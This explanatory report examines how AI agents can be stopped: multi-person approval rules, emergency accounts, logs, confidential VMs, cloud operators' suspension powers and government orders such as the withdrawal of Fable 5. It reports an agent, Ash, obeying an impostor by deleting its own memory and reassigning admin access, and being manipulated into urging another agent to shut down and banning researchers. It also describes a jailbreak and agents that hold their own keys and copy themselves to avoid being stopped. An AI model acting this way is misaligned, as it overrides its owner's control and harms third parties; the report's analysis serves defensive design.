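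Stolen credentials can also break the assumption of independence behind the estimate for wrongful stops. Suppose one administrator can reset all five passwords and has the same 1 per cent chance a year of turning malicious or having their credentials stolen. Whoever misuses the administrator's account can impersonate as many of the five employees as the rule requires. The chance of a wrongful stop under the two-approval rule then rises from 0.1 to about 1.1 per cent. This is still well below the figure for a single approval, but requiring more approvals could not bring it under 1 per cent.

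In February, AWS (2026) began emailing each approver in its service a six-digit code, which the approver must enter within ten minutes for the vote to count. The code is meant to stop administrators of the sign-in system from resetting approvers' credentials and voting in their place. But an administrator who also runs the company's mail server could presumably still read the codes, as could an AI agent with access to employees' inboxes.

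Employees can also conspire. To make this harder, the US standards body NIST suggests rotating the people who authorise sensitive commands, according to myctrl.tools' *AC-3(2) Dual Authorization*, which reproduces part of NIST's catalogue of security controls.

### Should stopping need fewer people than restarting?

In the Guillotine design described earlier, three of seven administrators can tighten a model's isolation, but relaxing it takes five. Many kill switches could sensibly follow the same pattern, because a stop is usually more urgent than a restart. If the freight company lets one employee stop the agent but requires three to restart it, it will fail to assemble three in 5.8 per cent of attempts. This matters little because the company can try again an hour later, with only some bookings delayed.

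The rule suits a stop that the company can undo. After the Stryker attack, the US cyber-security agency CISA (2026) urged organisations to require a second administrator's approval for high-impact actions such as wiping devices. The freight company's equivalent of wiping a device is EC2's "terminate" command, which by default erases the disks that a forced stop leaves intact. Requiring a second approval for a forced stop would delay it and protect much less.

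Some systems must also be restarted quickly. Suppose a hospital uses an AI system to watch patients' vital signs overnight and call a nurse when someone's condition worsens. If an employee wrongly stops it, a patient could die within minutes. Under the three-approval rule, the hospital would fail to assemble enough people in 5.8 per cent of cases, and probably more often at night. A system that balances supply and demand on a power grid has the same problem, since a wrongful stop or a slow restart could cause a blackout.

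An older version of NIST's control, reproduced in Tenable's *AC 3(2)*, exempted organisations from requiring two approvals when public or environmental safety needed an immediate response. NIST now asks them only to consider the risk that a two-person rule creates. The current wording is better for AI systems, because the exemption would encourage a hospital to let one person act without deciding which action is safe. Depending on the fault, the hospital might urgently need to stop the monitoring system or to bring it back.

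The number of approvals also matters less if something else can take over the system's work. NIST's guidance on contingency planning includes fallback to a manual mode, and NIST tells organisations to consider whether being able to disable a system automatically conflicts with keeping it running during an incident. If nurses can take over the monitoring within a minute, a wrongful stop does little harm, so the hospital can let any of them order one. If they can't, the hospital should require two people on the ward to agree to a stop, and let the same two restart an earlier version it trusts.

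### Separating the roles

A company can build these rules into the control plane by giving each person a role, which lists the commands they may use and the machines they may use them on. CISA advises giving each role only the permissions needed for its daily work. The freight company might divide the work like this.

| Action | Approvals | Who may do it |
|---|---|---|
| Pause the VM or cut its network | 1 | An automatic monitor, or any of the five employees |
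| Resume after an automatic pause | 1 | Any of the five |
| Force a stop | 1 | Any of the five |
| Restart after a forced stop | 3 | The five |
| Terminate the VM or delete its disk | 2 | Two administrators |
| Remove the lock that prevents deletion | 1 | A security manager who can't delete anything |
| Change who belongs to the five | 3 | The five |

Resuming after an automatic pause needs only one approval because monitors raise many false alarms, and gathering three people for each would soon become impractical. The last row matters as much as the others because a person who could add two friends to the five would need only one more vote to restart the agent.

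Once an AWS approval team is active, an administrator must get its consent to change its members or the number of approvals it needs, according to AWS's *Terms and concepts for Multi-party approval*. A request stays open for 24 hours, and the requested command runs automatically if enough members approve it. Each team must have three to twenty members and require at least two approvals.

A member who doesn't answer counts as voting no. This is the right default for a restart, but it is dangerous for a stop because an agent would keep running while everyone slept. AWS advises against using the service for commands that must run immediately. AWS's *What is Multi-party approval?* (2026), a January draft for its European cloud, lists only backup operations as commands the service can protect. The freight company could use it to control access to protected backups after an agent had compromised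 its main account. To require three approvals for a restart, the company would have to write its own program to hold the restart permission and check the votes.

### Signing in during an emergency

CISA also recommends sign-in methods that resist phishing, in which a fake website tricks someone into typing a password. One example is a passkey, a secret stored on a device. It works only with the genuine website, so the employee has nothing to type into a fake one.

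Strong security can also lock everyone out. Microsoft describes a company in which every administrator has to request approval before using their powers. If the company has named no approvers, administrators whose powers are already active have to approve the requests, and if there are none, nobody can.

To avoid this, Microsoft advises organisations to keep at least two emergency accounts, often called "break-glass" accounts after the glass over a fire alarm. These accounts should have credentials that never expire and a different sign-in method from everyday accounts, so that one outage doesn't disable both kinds of account. The organisation should exempt them from rules that might block a sign-in, store their credentials in separate fireproof safes, and alert other administrators whenever somebody uses one. Microsoft recommends testing them at least every 90 days and after changes in IT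 staff. A device used for signing in should be able to connect through two networks that don't fail together, such as the building's wireless network and a mobile phone network.

AWS gives similar advice, and one of its emergency arrangements shows how a backup can share a weakness with the system it backs up. The arrangement works when AWS's own sign-in service fails, but AWS notes that it still needs the customer's outside identity provider. Customers who want to avoid that dependence can use break-glass accounts, which AWS strongly recommends protecting with a hardware device. In *Break glass access*, AWS also tells customers to make sure that these accounts can bypass organisation-wide restrictions in an emergency. Customers have to set up emergency access beforehand, because an outage may lock them out of the tools they need to create it.

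Both companies have broader emergencies than a runaway agent in mind. Microsoft's emergency accounts can administer almost everything, so a thief who stole one could do far more than stop the agent. The freight company should give each of the five employees a separate emergency account that can stop the agent's VMs and do nothing else. Microsoft allows individual accounts because they make people accountable and let them act remotely. If the employees had to fetch a shared key from a safe, the agent could do its damage before they stopped it.

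### Locks, logs and the agent's own access

A deletion lock prevents the control plane from deleting a machine or disk until somebody removes the lock. This protects the evidence if an employee chooses "terminate" in a panic, but it doesn't stop sabotage by an employee who can also remove the lock. The table therefore assigns lock removal to somebody who can't delete anything. Some locks can also interfere with the kill switch. EC2's stop protection setting, for example, blocks ordinary stop requests, so the company should check that it is off for the agent's VM and restrict who can turn it on.

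The company also needs a record of every use of the switch, and TechTarget recommends logging which switch somebody used, when and why. A holder who expects to explain a stop is less likely to order one out of spite, and an honest holder can use the record to show that a stop was reasonable.

Such a record is useful only if nobody can quietly rewrite it. In a tamper-evident log, each entry carries a short code, called a hash, that a program calculates from the entry's contents and the previous entry's hash. Anyone who changes an old entry also changes its hash, which then no longer matches the one used to calculate the next entry's hash. An intruder with control of the whole log could recalculate every hash from that point on, so the company should regularly send the latest hash to an outsider, such as its auditor, who would notice the difference. This reveals tampering but doesn't prevent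 it, so the company should also keep a copy of the log in an account that neither the agent nor the five employees can alter.

The agent must not be able to impersonate an employee either, and keeping control-plane credentials out of the VM is not enough to prevent this. The freight company's agent reads customers' emails. If the company also gave it access to staff inboxes to save time, it could read password-reset links and approval codes. The agent should have its own mailbox and no access to the company's password manager or employees' chat accounts.

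### The impostor in *Agents of Chaos*

The agent mentioned earlier, which obeyed a stranger who had copied its owner's display name, was one of several AI agents tested in *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026). The agents had their own VMs, email accounts and access to Discord, a chat service. Twenty researchers spent two weeks interacting with them and trying to make them fail.

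An agent called Ash belonged to a researcher called Chris. Another researcher repeatedly asked Ash for private information about other people, and Ash refused and referred the researcher to Chris. The researcher then changed their display name to "Chris" and tried again in the same Discord channel. Every Discord account also has a permanent user ID, and Ash detected that this one wasn't Chris's and refused again.

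The researcher opened a new private channel, where Ash had no record of the earlier conversation. This time Ash accepted the display name as proof of identity. On the researcher's orders, it deleted the files containing its memory, tool settings and records of dealings with people, changed its own name and reassigned administrative access. It is less clear whether Ash shut down. Shapira and colleagues write in their summary that it complied with a shutdown order, but they describe the accompanying screenshot as showing only that it began preparing to shut down.

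They suggest writing the owner's permanent ID into the agent's instructions, and note that cryptographic or multi-factor authentication would be more reliable across different services. The ID would have helped Ash, but the model would still have had to make the comparison itself, and it could edit its own instructions. An ordinary program should compare the IDs before passing a privileged order to the model. That check would have rejected the impostor in both channels, but it wouldn't catch somebody who had stolen Chris's actual account, so a shutdown or deletion should also require a passkey.

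Separate roles would have limited the damage even after the trick worked. The impostor could talk Ash into deleting its own configuration and appointing a new administrator only because Ash had the power to do both. The VM's web interface required a token, and Shapira and colleagues don't report that the impostor obtained it, so Chris could presumably still have stopped the VM from outside.

Several researchers tried and failed to impersonate an owner before one of them succeeded, so a company that tests its agent with a few fake messages could easily conclude, wrongly, that the agent is safe.

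### Should a program hold the switch?

A program can operate the switch at any hour, which makes it an attractive addition to the five employees. TechTarget describes automatic "circuit breakers" that halt an agent when it passes a limit on spending or activity, and treats the manual button as a last resort for faults they miss.

How much a monitor helps depends on the rule it joins. Suppose the hospital has five holders with the same invented figures as the freight company's employees, and requires two approvals for a stop. It adds a monitor that recognises 95 per cent of real emergencies and counts as one approval. When the monitor raises the alarm, the hospital needs to reach only one person; otherwise it still needs two. The chance of failure is now

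0.95 × 0.00032 + 0.05 × 0.00672 ≈ 0.00064,

or about 0.06 per cent, roughly a tenth of what it was. But if the monitor raises false alarms every day, a malicious employee only has to wait for one. The chance of a wrongful stop then returns to 4.9 per cent, as though any one person could act. A monitor should therefore count as an approval only if its false alarms are rare.

At the freight company, where one approval is enough, the monitor could stop the agent alone. It should be allowed to pause the VM or cut its network, but not to delete anything or resume the agent. Outsiders could exploit even this limited power. If a competitor learned that 100 emails an hour triggers a pause, it could send enough enquiries to make the agent reach that limit. The company should keep the limits private and have an employee investigate repeated pauses.

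A language model could recognise problems that no fixed limit would catch, such as a polite email that gives away a customer's address. Bengio and colleagues describe a framework from IBM in which auxiliary agents watch the main agent, so people don't have to rely on the main agent's own reports. Shapira and colleagues saw one agent warn another that a researcher was manipulating it, and the two then agreed on a safety policy.

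But an AI system that can stop others is also worth manipulating. In another of Shapira and colleagues' cases, an outsider persuaded Ash to help write a "constitution" for its Discord server and keep a link to it in its memory. The outsider, who could still edit the document, added a holiday called "Agents' Security Test Day", on which Ash was to get other agents to shut down. When the outsider reminded it of the date, Ash emailed another agent, which it had no power to stop, and tried to manipulate it into shutting down. Ash could remove people from the server, and when the outsider added a list of banned members to the document, it removed them, including some of the researchers.

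If Ash had held a kill switch, the outsider could probably have used it. A language model that monitors an agent for trouble should therefore send its warnings to an ordinary program that accepts only requests to pause a single named VM and limits how many it pauses per hour. The model should also come from a different developer than the agent, because two copies of one model are likely to be fooled by the same trick.

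## Can the operator override the system's owner?

The freight company's five employees share the company's kill switch, but the cloud provider has its own. As the operator, the provider runs the host beneath the company's VM and can stop the VM without anyone's vote. An operator can almost always stop the owner's system, and its contract usually allows this on broad grounds. It is less clear whether the operator should, because it seldom knows how a stop will affect the people who depend on the agent.

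### What the operator is able to do

The operator controls the VM's processor time, network and power, so it can use any of the stopping methods described earlier. With an ordinary VM, it can also read the guest's memory, copy the agent's passwords and change its instructions.

A confidential VM is the hardest case for this power, because chip makers designed it to keep the host out. The processor encrypts the VM's memory with a key that the host can't read. *Hardware VM Isolation in the Cloud*, an article about AMD's version, SEV-SNP, says that Microsoft, AWS and Google use it in their clouds. In AMD's benchmark tests, the protection slowed the work by only about 2 to 4 per cent.

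AMD (2020) designed SEV-SNP to protect the secrecy and integrity of a guest's memory. A host that reads this memory sees only encrypted bytes. The guest always reads back the value it last wrote or gets an error, so the host can't substitute old or false data undetected. But AMD does not promise that the guest will get to run. The host can always regain control of the processor, for example through a hardware timer, and can end a guest "at any time without the consent of that VM".

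Intel's equivalent, TDX, has the same limit. Intel leaves the host in charge of resources and says that protecting a guest from denial of service by the host is not a security objective. Nvidia's confidential mode extends the protection to graphics processors. In *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025) exclude attacks in which the host removes the customer's network access or disconnects the processor's power, and note that software can't block them. Better encryption won't change this, because it can't force anyone to supply electricity.

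| What the operator can do | Ordinary VM | Confidential VM |
|---|---|---|
| Pause the VM or force it to stop | Yes | Yes |
| Cut its network or power | Yes | Yes |
| Read the agent's prompts and passwords in memory | Yes | No, unless the protection has a flaw |
| Change the agent's instructions in memory | Yes | No, unless the protection has a flaw |
| Start it again from its disk | Yes, unless the owner has encrypted the disk | Only with the disk key, which the owner can keep elsewhere |

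Stopping a machine is therefore different from controlling the system on it. The article on SEV-SNP compares the customer to a tenant who doesn't expect the landlord to install cameras. The landlord can still turn off the electricity, but can't sign cheques in the tenant's name. Similarly, the operator of a confidential VM can only take options away from the freight company's agent, and can't order it to pay a different haulier. If the operator blocked the booking system but left email working, the agent could still email customers but couldn't rebook their shipments.

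Confidential VMs also give the operator less information for deciding whether to stop the agent. The host can still pause the VM, but investigators can't read the copy of its memory that they would normally examine. The operator has to judge the agent by outside signs, such as how much data it sends, where the data goes and who complains. AMD notes that a host may be able to identify the program a guest is running from the guest's patterns of memory access, but this reveals little about what the agent intends.

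The secrecy isn't absolute either. *Security Assessment of Intel TDX with Support for Live Migration* (Swidowski, Moghimi et al., 2026) describes a review that Google carried out with Intel in 2025. The reviewers found one flaw that let the host fully compromise a confidential VM, and four that could leak confidential memory from the software module that manages such VMs. Intel says it has fixed all five, and Google found no evidence that anyone had exploited them against its customers. Before the fixes, a hostile operator could have used the worst flaw to take control of an agent it was only supposed to be able to stop.

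### What the owner can do in return

The owner can't force a host to keep running a VM, so it has to prepare a replacement elsewhere. It can't rely on live migration, which moves a running VM from one host to another, because the hosts carry it out and an operator that wants to stop the agent would not take part. Swidowski and colleagues explain that the two hosts pass the VM's encrypted contents between them and that the VM is unaware of the move.

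The freight company therefore needs its own copies, in an account with another provider. Suppose it backs up the agent's disk every hour and can start a replacement in three hours. If the operator stopped the agent, the company would lose up to an hour of records and three hours of work. NEPIC's *Kill switches in artificial intelligence*, a legal article for British businesses, describes an accountancy firm whose agent takes on new clients. The firm might tolerate losing the agent for a few days, but losing it for weeks or months could be disastrous. NEPIC adds that some insurance policies cover the cost of such an interruption even if there was no cyber-attack.

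The company can also keep the key to the VM's encrypted disk on a server that the operator doesn't control. When a confidential VM starts, it can obtain a report, signed by the processor, on its initial software and the hardware beneath it, a process called attestation. The key server checks the report and releases the key only if nobody has tampered with the software. The operator can still end the VM, but it can't start an altered copy. Withholding the key also gives the company a partial kill switch, which prevents the next start but doesn't affect a VM that is already running.

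Automatic replacement is as risky here as it is within one cloud. If the operator stops the freight company's agent for leaking addresses, the same agent could start up at the other provider. A person should therefore find out why the first machine stopped before approving the second.

A second host does not help if the developer has withdrawn the model. NEPIC suggests preparing to switch to another AI provider. It also suggests using older models where they do the job well enough, because suppliers are less likely to have to disable them.

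### What the contracts allow

AWS's customer agreement gives it broad authority to suspend customers. ConductAtlas, a website that tracks companies' terms, quotes the main clause in *Immediate Account Suspension Authority*. AWS may suspend all or part of a customer's services if it reasonably determines that the customer's use poses a security risk to AWS's services or any third party, or could harm AWS's systems or other customers. ConductAtlas' *Immediate Suspension Without Notice* lists further grounds, including possible liability for AWS, fraud, breach of the agreement, missed payments and insolvency. Despite that misleading title, AWS does have to give notice, but it can do so at the moment of suspension, and the customer has no right to fix the problem first.

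These grounds would cover both an agent that was leaking addresses and a safe agent whose owner had forgotten to pay a bill.

AWS has been more lenient about prohibited content, such as material that infringes copyright. Under an earlier version of its service terms, AWS would notify the customer and wait two business days before removing the content or suspending the service.

A suspended customer gets no service credits, AWS's compensation for downtime. AWS may end the agreement if the customer could fix the cause of the suspension but hasn't within 30 days. A customer that has lost access to its account may be unable to retrieve its data, so ConductAtlas advises downloading or moving critical data beforehand.

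Model developers reserve similar powers. Anthropic's standard terms, as quoted by NEPIC, let it suspend a customer if the law prohibits the service or if providing it would become materially more expensive. Anthropic accepts no liability for the consequences, including lost data and profits. The freight company could therefore lose the model because Anthropic's costs rose, even if it supervised its agent perfectly.

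ConductAtlas also quotes an OpenAI clause that allows suspension if the customer breaks the terms, if the law requires it, or if OpenAI decides "in our sole discretion" that it is necessary to prevent harm. OpenAI says it will try to give advance notice. A customer would probably find this clause harder to challenge than AWS's, which requires AWS to be reasonable.

ConductAtlas finds clauses allowing immediate suspension in the terms of 276 of 352 platforms, or 78 per cent. Some suppliers give customers more protection. According to terms quoted by ConductAtlas, Workday, which sells business software, promises a warning or time to fix the problem before it ends a contract for breach, unless the breach justifies immediate termination.

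Under their terms, AWS, Anthropic and OpenAI "may" suspend a customer, so they are allowed but not required to do it. People whose addresses the agent is leaking can't rely on such a clause to make AWS act. The clauses do give an operator the legal authority that Perez found missing in many incidents, but only over its own customers, and the operator may still see no advantage in using it.

### Why domestic hosting doesn't remove the supplier's power

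NEPIC explains that a foreign supplier can use its kill switch on a British company's service even if the service runs in a British data centre, because the supplier can connect to the data centre from abroad. Local hosting can help the company comply with data-protection law, but control depends on who holds the credentials for the machines.

To be independent of the supplier, the local operator would need to be able to keep the service running alone. It would need its own copy of the model, full control of the hosts, and software that doesn't depend on a licence renewed from abroad. The freight company could get closest to this by running an openly released model on its own machines. No cloud provider or model developer could then suspend the service, but the company would have become its own operator. If its agent attacked somebody, no independent operator could intervene.

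### When should the operator step in?

An operator can often act faster than its customer. A large cloud provider has staff on duty all night and hears from other firms when an agent attacks them. It may soon have better tools too. According to IT Brew, Nvidia's Sentry, launched in September 2026, is among the hardware-level products that aim to monitor agents and quarantine those that go outside their boundaries. But the operator can see that data is moving without knowing why. A large transfer to another provider at night could be theft or the freight company's hourly backup.

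The operator can also protect people whom the owner might neglect. The customers whose addresses are leaking did not choose the agent's safeguards, and the freight company may care more about its shipments than about the customers' privacy. But the operator has its own interests, which its contract can distort.

Suppose a day's stop would cost the freight company $10,000, and the agent, if it really is misbehaving, would do $50,000 of harm to other people that day. (These figures are invented.) Counting everyone's losses, a stop is worthwhile if the chance of misbehaviour is above

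10,000 ÷ 50,000 = 20 per cent.

The operator's own calculation is different. Suppose it would have to pay a fifth of any harm to others, or $10,000, and would lose $30 in fees by suspending the VM. If it has no liability for mistaken suspensions, it gains by stopping the agent whenever the chance of misbehaviour is above

30 ÷ 10,000 = 0.3 per cent.

The operator would therefore stop many harmless agents. But if the customer paid $20,000 a day, the operator would lose money by stopping the agent, even if it were certain that the agent was misbehaving. The operator thus has a reason to stop small customers' agents too readily and to leave large customers' agents running even when they harm people.

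Liability for mistakes would correct much of the first problem. If the operator also had to pay a fifth of the owner's loss from a mistaken stop, or $2,000, its threshold *p* would satisfy

10,000*p* = 30 + 2,000(1 − *p*),

which gives about 17 per cent, close to the 20 per cent that is best overall. This wouldn't help with the large customer, whose fees are more than the operator could ever owe. There, the remedy might have to be a government order, which the next section covers.

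The owner's best argument is that it knows what a stop would do. The operator sees that a machine is busy, but the freight company knows that its agent is halfway through finding a lorry for the vaccines. The company can tell the operator in advance which connections to cut first and whom to phone about urgent shipments, but it can't foresee everything. Bengio and colleagues conclude that no single party can ensure that agents are safe, because responsibility for them is spread across developers, deployers, cloud providers and open-source projects.

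Owners also depend heavily on their operators, which makes abuse possible. A cloud provider that sells its own AI agents could suspend a competitor's agents and claim they were a security risk. Fear of losing other customers may deter the provider, but only weakly if those customers would find it hard to leave. The operator should have to give written reasons for each suspension, and someone outside its AI business should review them.

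On balance, the operator should be able to override the owner immediately, but only by taking reversible steps to prevent serious harm to other people. It should not delete the system, read its data, or keep it suspended without explaining why. If only the owner is likely to be harmed, the operator should give a warning and let the owner decide.

### Four conflicts at the freight company

Suppose the company orders a forced stop, but the VM hangs while stopping. The company asks the provider to cut the host's power, and the provider refuses because forty other customers have VMs on the same host. The provider is right to refuse that method, but it still has to stop the agent. The provider can disconnect the VM or stop giving it processor time without affecting the other customers.

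The operator should normally obey an owner's order to stop, even if it loses fees by doing so. In TechTarget's *AI Kill Switch Act raises questions for CIOs*, the lawyer Nikki Bhargava says that some companies already ask AI vendors for contract terms resembling a kill switch, because they can't unplug a system that runs on somebody else's machines. Such a term should set a deadline, measured in minutes, for stopping the system. While it waits, the company can revoke the agent's credentials and ask the developer to refuse the agent's requests.

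In the opposite conflict, the provider sees the agent trying thousands of passwords on another customer's server and wants to stop it. The freight company objects that the agent is only testing software and that the vaccines still have no lorry. The provider should immediately block the agent's connection to that server, because the freight company can't consent to an attack for the other customer. The agent can then still finish the booking. If it turns to other targets, the provider should cut its whole network connection and tell the freight company, whose staff can book the lorry by telephone.

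The provider may then refuse to run the agent until the company has fixed it, but it should not withhold the company's data as leverage. It should hand over a copy of the disk within a fixed time. The company could misuse the copy by starting the faulty agent elsewhere, so the provider should also warn the customer whose server the agent attacked.

The provider may detect a leak at three in the morning and be unable to reach the owner. Having the phone numbers of all five employees instead of one makes that much less likely, but the leak would continue while the provider called them. The company should agree in advance that the provider may cut the network first and call afterwards, but may never terminate the VM.

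The last conflict arises when a thief takes over the company's cloud account. The provider's software cannot distinguish the thief from the owner. The thief might ask the provider to lift a suspension so that the agent can continue leaking data, or might terminate the VM to destroy evidence. An employee could phone the provider to report the theft, but an impostor could make the same call to lock the company out.

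The provider can pause the VM before deciding whom to believe, and refuse to restart it or delete anything in the meantime. It can then call a number that the company registered well before the dispute, ignoring any contact details changed in the past week. If the report was false, the company has lost a few hours of bookings. The hospital from the previous section couldn't accept even a short pause in monitoring its patients, so it should arrange in advance for ward staff to confirm that the system must stay on.

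### Agents whose keys nobody holds

Somebody could also set up an agent so that no person has the owner's powers. A confidential VM can generate a pair of cryptographic keys in its encrypted memory and never reveal the private one. The agent could use that key to control its money and accounts, and its designer could delete every other way of logging in. If a key server automatically releases the disk key to any machine that passes attestation, the agent can also restart without a person's approval.

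The operator can still stop this agent, because the host doesn't need the guest's keys to withhold processor time or power. A developer that serves the agent's model can refuse its requests, although this has no effect if the VM holds the weights. Whoever runs the key server can stop the VM from starting again, and a bank can freeze the agent's account. If the agent can't pay its bills, the cloud provider can suspend it.

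Expiring credentials would provide another check, because somebody outside the agent has to decide whether to renew them. Jim Sherlock of the cyber-security company ProCircular told IT Brew that he recommends them so that "agents don't operate in perpetuity".

Finding every copy of the agent may be harder than stopping one. With money and a way to open accounts, the agent could rent machines from several operators and run a copy on each. Each operator could stop only the copy on its own hosts, and the encryption would prevent the operator from looking inside its other VMs for more copies. The best place to intervene would be something all the copies share, such as the model server or the account used to pay for the machines.

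Ending such an agent could also do permanent damage. Nertney and Mandakolathur explain that the keys protecting the memory of a VM and its graphics processor are lost when the VM ends or the processor resets. If the agent's private key existed only in that memory, any money or data the agent controlled with it could become inaccessible, including its customers' money. The operator should therefore cut the network and pause the VM, and end it only after finding out who would lose money or data.

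Even if an agent has no key-holder, somebody wrote it and somebody opened its first cloud account. Bhargava says that some American states reject the defence that the AI itself was to blame, and require an entity to take responsibility. But by the time anyone is held responsible, the harm has happened and the designer can no longer stop the agent. Cloud providers could reduce this risk by requiring in their terms that a named person or company keeps the means to stop each agent they host.

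## When can a government order an AI system to be stopped?

Contracts let cloud providers and developers suspend a customer, but rarely require them to. A government can require it if a law gives it the power. Few laws give this power over AI systems, so when the US government wanted to block foreigners' access to two of Anthropic's models in June 2026, it used export controls.

### The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5

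Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of the same model, on 9 June. Fable 5 went to the public with strong safeguards against its use for hacking, while Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards, went to a small group of organisations that use it to defend computer systems. Three days later, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order covered even the company's own foreign employees and gave no details of the security concern behind it.

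The order took effect at once, and Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. Its other models stayed available. *The Fable Fiasco*, a critique by the Washington think tank R Street Institute, points out that people register for a cloud model with an email address and a form that doesn't ask their nationality. They can easily disguise which country they are in, and knowing that an engineer is in San Francisco doesn't reveal the engineer's nationality.

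| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases both models |
| 12 June, 5:21 p.m. Eastern time | Anthropic receives the order, and withdraws both models within hours |
| 16 June | Bloomberg publishes the Commerce Department's letter |
| 23 June | A customer, Legion LegalTech, challenges the order in court |
| 26 June | The government lets selected US organisations use Mythos 5 again |
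| 30 June | The government lifts the controls |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns worldwide |

The dispute began when researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, reported a "jailbreak", a way around Fable 5's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the jailbroken model identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them.

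Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, reports the government's side as told by David Sacks, the former White House AI czar. Sacks said that officials asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, that Anthropic refused, and that the government issued the order reluctantly, as a last resort. He said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon".

Anthropic replied that the technique amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws, which people who defend computer systems do every day. The company later gave the same tasks to older and weaker models. Several found the same vulnerabilities, and all eight models it tested on the exploit could write the same demonstration.

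If those tests are right, the report was poor evidence that Fable 5 posed a special danger. Anthropic ran the tests itself, but it named the models, so other researchers who have the Amazon report could check the result. The government gave Anthropic only spoken evidence at first. Officials might reasonably have feared that a jailbreak that worked on a minor task would also work on a serious one, but they did not publish an argument for this.

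The classifier that Anthropic trained before the models returned blocks the technique in over 99 per cent of cases, but it also blocks more harmless programming requests than before. Anthropic says that government researchers tested the old and new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong. If that includes the old safeguards, it is hard to see why Anthropic had to withdraw the models for more than two weeks.

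### Was the order lawful?

Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. The letter takes effect without the public consultation that a new regulation requires. Commerce has regularly sent such letters to control exports of chips and chip-making equipment to China, according to Just Security, a law and policy website.

The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies the two provisions the letter relied on. One, in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, authorises interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other, in the export regulations, lets Commerce require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepts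 that the models' reported hacking abilities give concern about this risk a factual basis, but says nobody had used these grounds before to require a licence for every foreigner in the world.

The main legal question is whether using a model over the internet counts as exporting it. US law treats releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export to that person's home country. Giving a foreign engineer a copy of the model's weights would probably count as an export, but a customer who types a question and receives an answer never sees the weights or the source code.

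Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that giving foreigners a model's answers counts as a release. The rule on releases inside the United States covers source code, which programmers write, but excludes object code, the version that a computer runs. People can sometimes reconstruct source code from object code with enough effort. The government could argue that foreigners can also copy a model through distillation, which means asking it huge numbers of questions and training another model on the answers. But if the chance of reconstruction doesn't make object code a release, the chance of distillation probably doesn't make an answer one either.

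The Commerce Department's earlier opinions also weaken its case. In 2009, 2011 and 2014 it published opinions that using cloud software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought existing law didn't cover it.

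Rozenshtein, a law professor, considers the government's authority plausible. The regulations define technology to include information needed to develop or use controlled items, and a model's answer might contain such information. This theory would justify blocking dangerous answers more easily than blocking every foreign user. To justify the broader block, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's filters were too weak to block only the dangerous answers, which the two sides disputed.

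Legion LegalTech, which has employees in Canada, asked a court to strike down the order, arguing that it exceeded Commerce's powers. The government lifted the controls a week later, which left the court with less to decide, but another company could receive the same kind of letter.

A government can also get a company to hold back an AI system without ordering it to. Perez reports that OpenAI delayed its GPT-5.6 models in June at the government's request, under protest. The request rested on voluntary agreements. An executive order of 2 June had set up further voluntary cooperation with AI companies but did not specify who could halt a model. Such requests are quick and flexible, but a company that depends on the government's goodwill may find them hard to refuse, and its customers have no government decision to challenge in court.

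### Powers in Europe and Asia

The EU's AI Act places duties on companies as well as giving powers to authorities. Article 14(4)(e) requires the company that supplies a high-risk system to provide the stop button mentioned earlier. Under Article 26(5), the system's owner, which the Act calls the deployer, must suspend use and inform the supplier and the authorities if it has reason to think that using the system as instructed endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights.

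These two duties do not apply yet. The EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems used in sensitive areas such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices, as the National Law Review reported in July 2026. The hospital's patient monitor from the earlier example would probably fall under the later date. The freight company's booking agent is probably not high-risk, so neither duty would apply to it.

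Under Article 79, a national authority evaluates an AI system if it has sufficient reason to think the system presents a risk. If it finds a breach of the Act, it tells the "relevant operator" (in the Act's broad sense) to correct, withdraw or recall the system, normally within 15 working days. If the operator doesn't comply, the authority can restrict or withdraw the system in its own country. Other member states and the European Commission then usually have three months to object. If none of them does, the measure applies throughout the EU.

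This procedure is better suited to a faulty product than to an attack in progress. It also requires an authority to find a breach, and fewer rules apply until the high-risk duties begin. Article 82, however, lets an authority act against a high-risk system that complies with all the rules but is still dangerous.

For general-purpose models like Fable 5, the power belongs to the European Commission. Under Article 93 of the EU AI Act, it can ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model where this is "necessary and appropriate". It can also ask for specific safeguards if an evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk in the EU. These are formally requests, but the Commission can fine a developer that ignores them.

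| Law | Who can order what | On what evidence |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 79 | A national authority can require correction, withdrawal or recall of a system | An evaluation that finds a breach |
| EU AI Act, Article 93 | The Commission can have a general-purpose model restricted, withdrawn or recalled | That the measure is necessary and appropriate |
| Korea's Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization | The head of a central government agency can request an emergency shutdown | A need to prevent urgent harm to somebody's life or body |
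| China's interim measures on generative AI | Regulators can order a provider to suspend its service | A serious breach, or a refusal to correct one |
| Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence | The authorities can require suspension, withdrawal or reassessment of a system | A serious incident |

Korea's law comes closest to a public kill switch. A company must comply with the authorities' request unless it has a justifiable reason not to, and the authorities don't first have to prove that it broke a rule. China's measures work more like suspending a business licence, because they punish a provider for disobeying the rules. They would be slower to use against a provider that lost control of its system despite following every rule.

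### How often the power is missing

Perez surveyed forty AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam. Only seven contain binding requirements about stopping AI systems. He found that US state AI laws require companies to report, assess or disclose risks but give nobody the power to halt a system.

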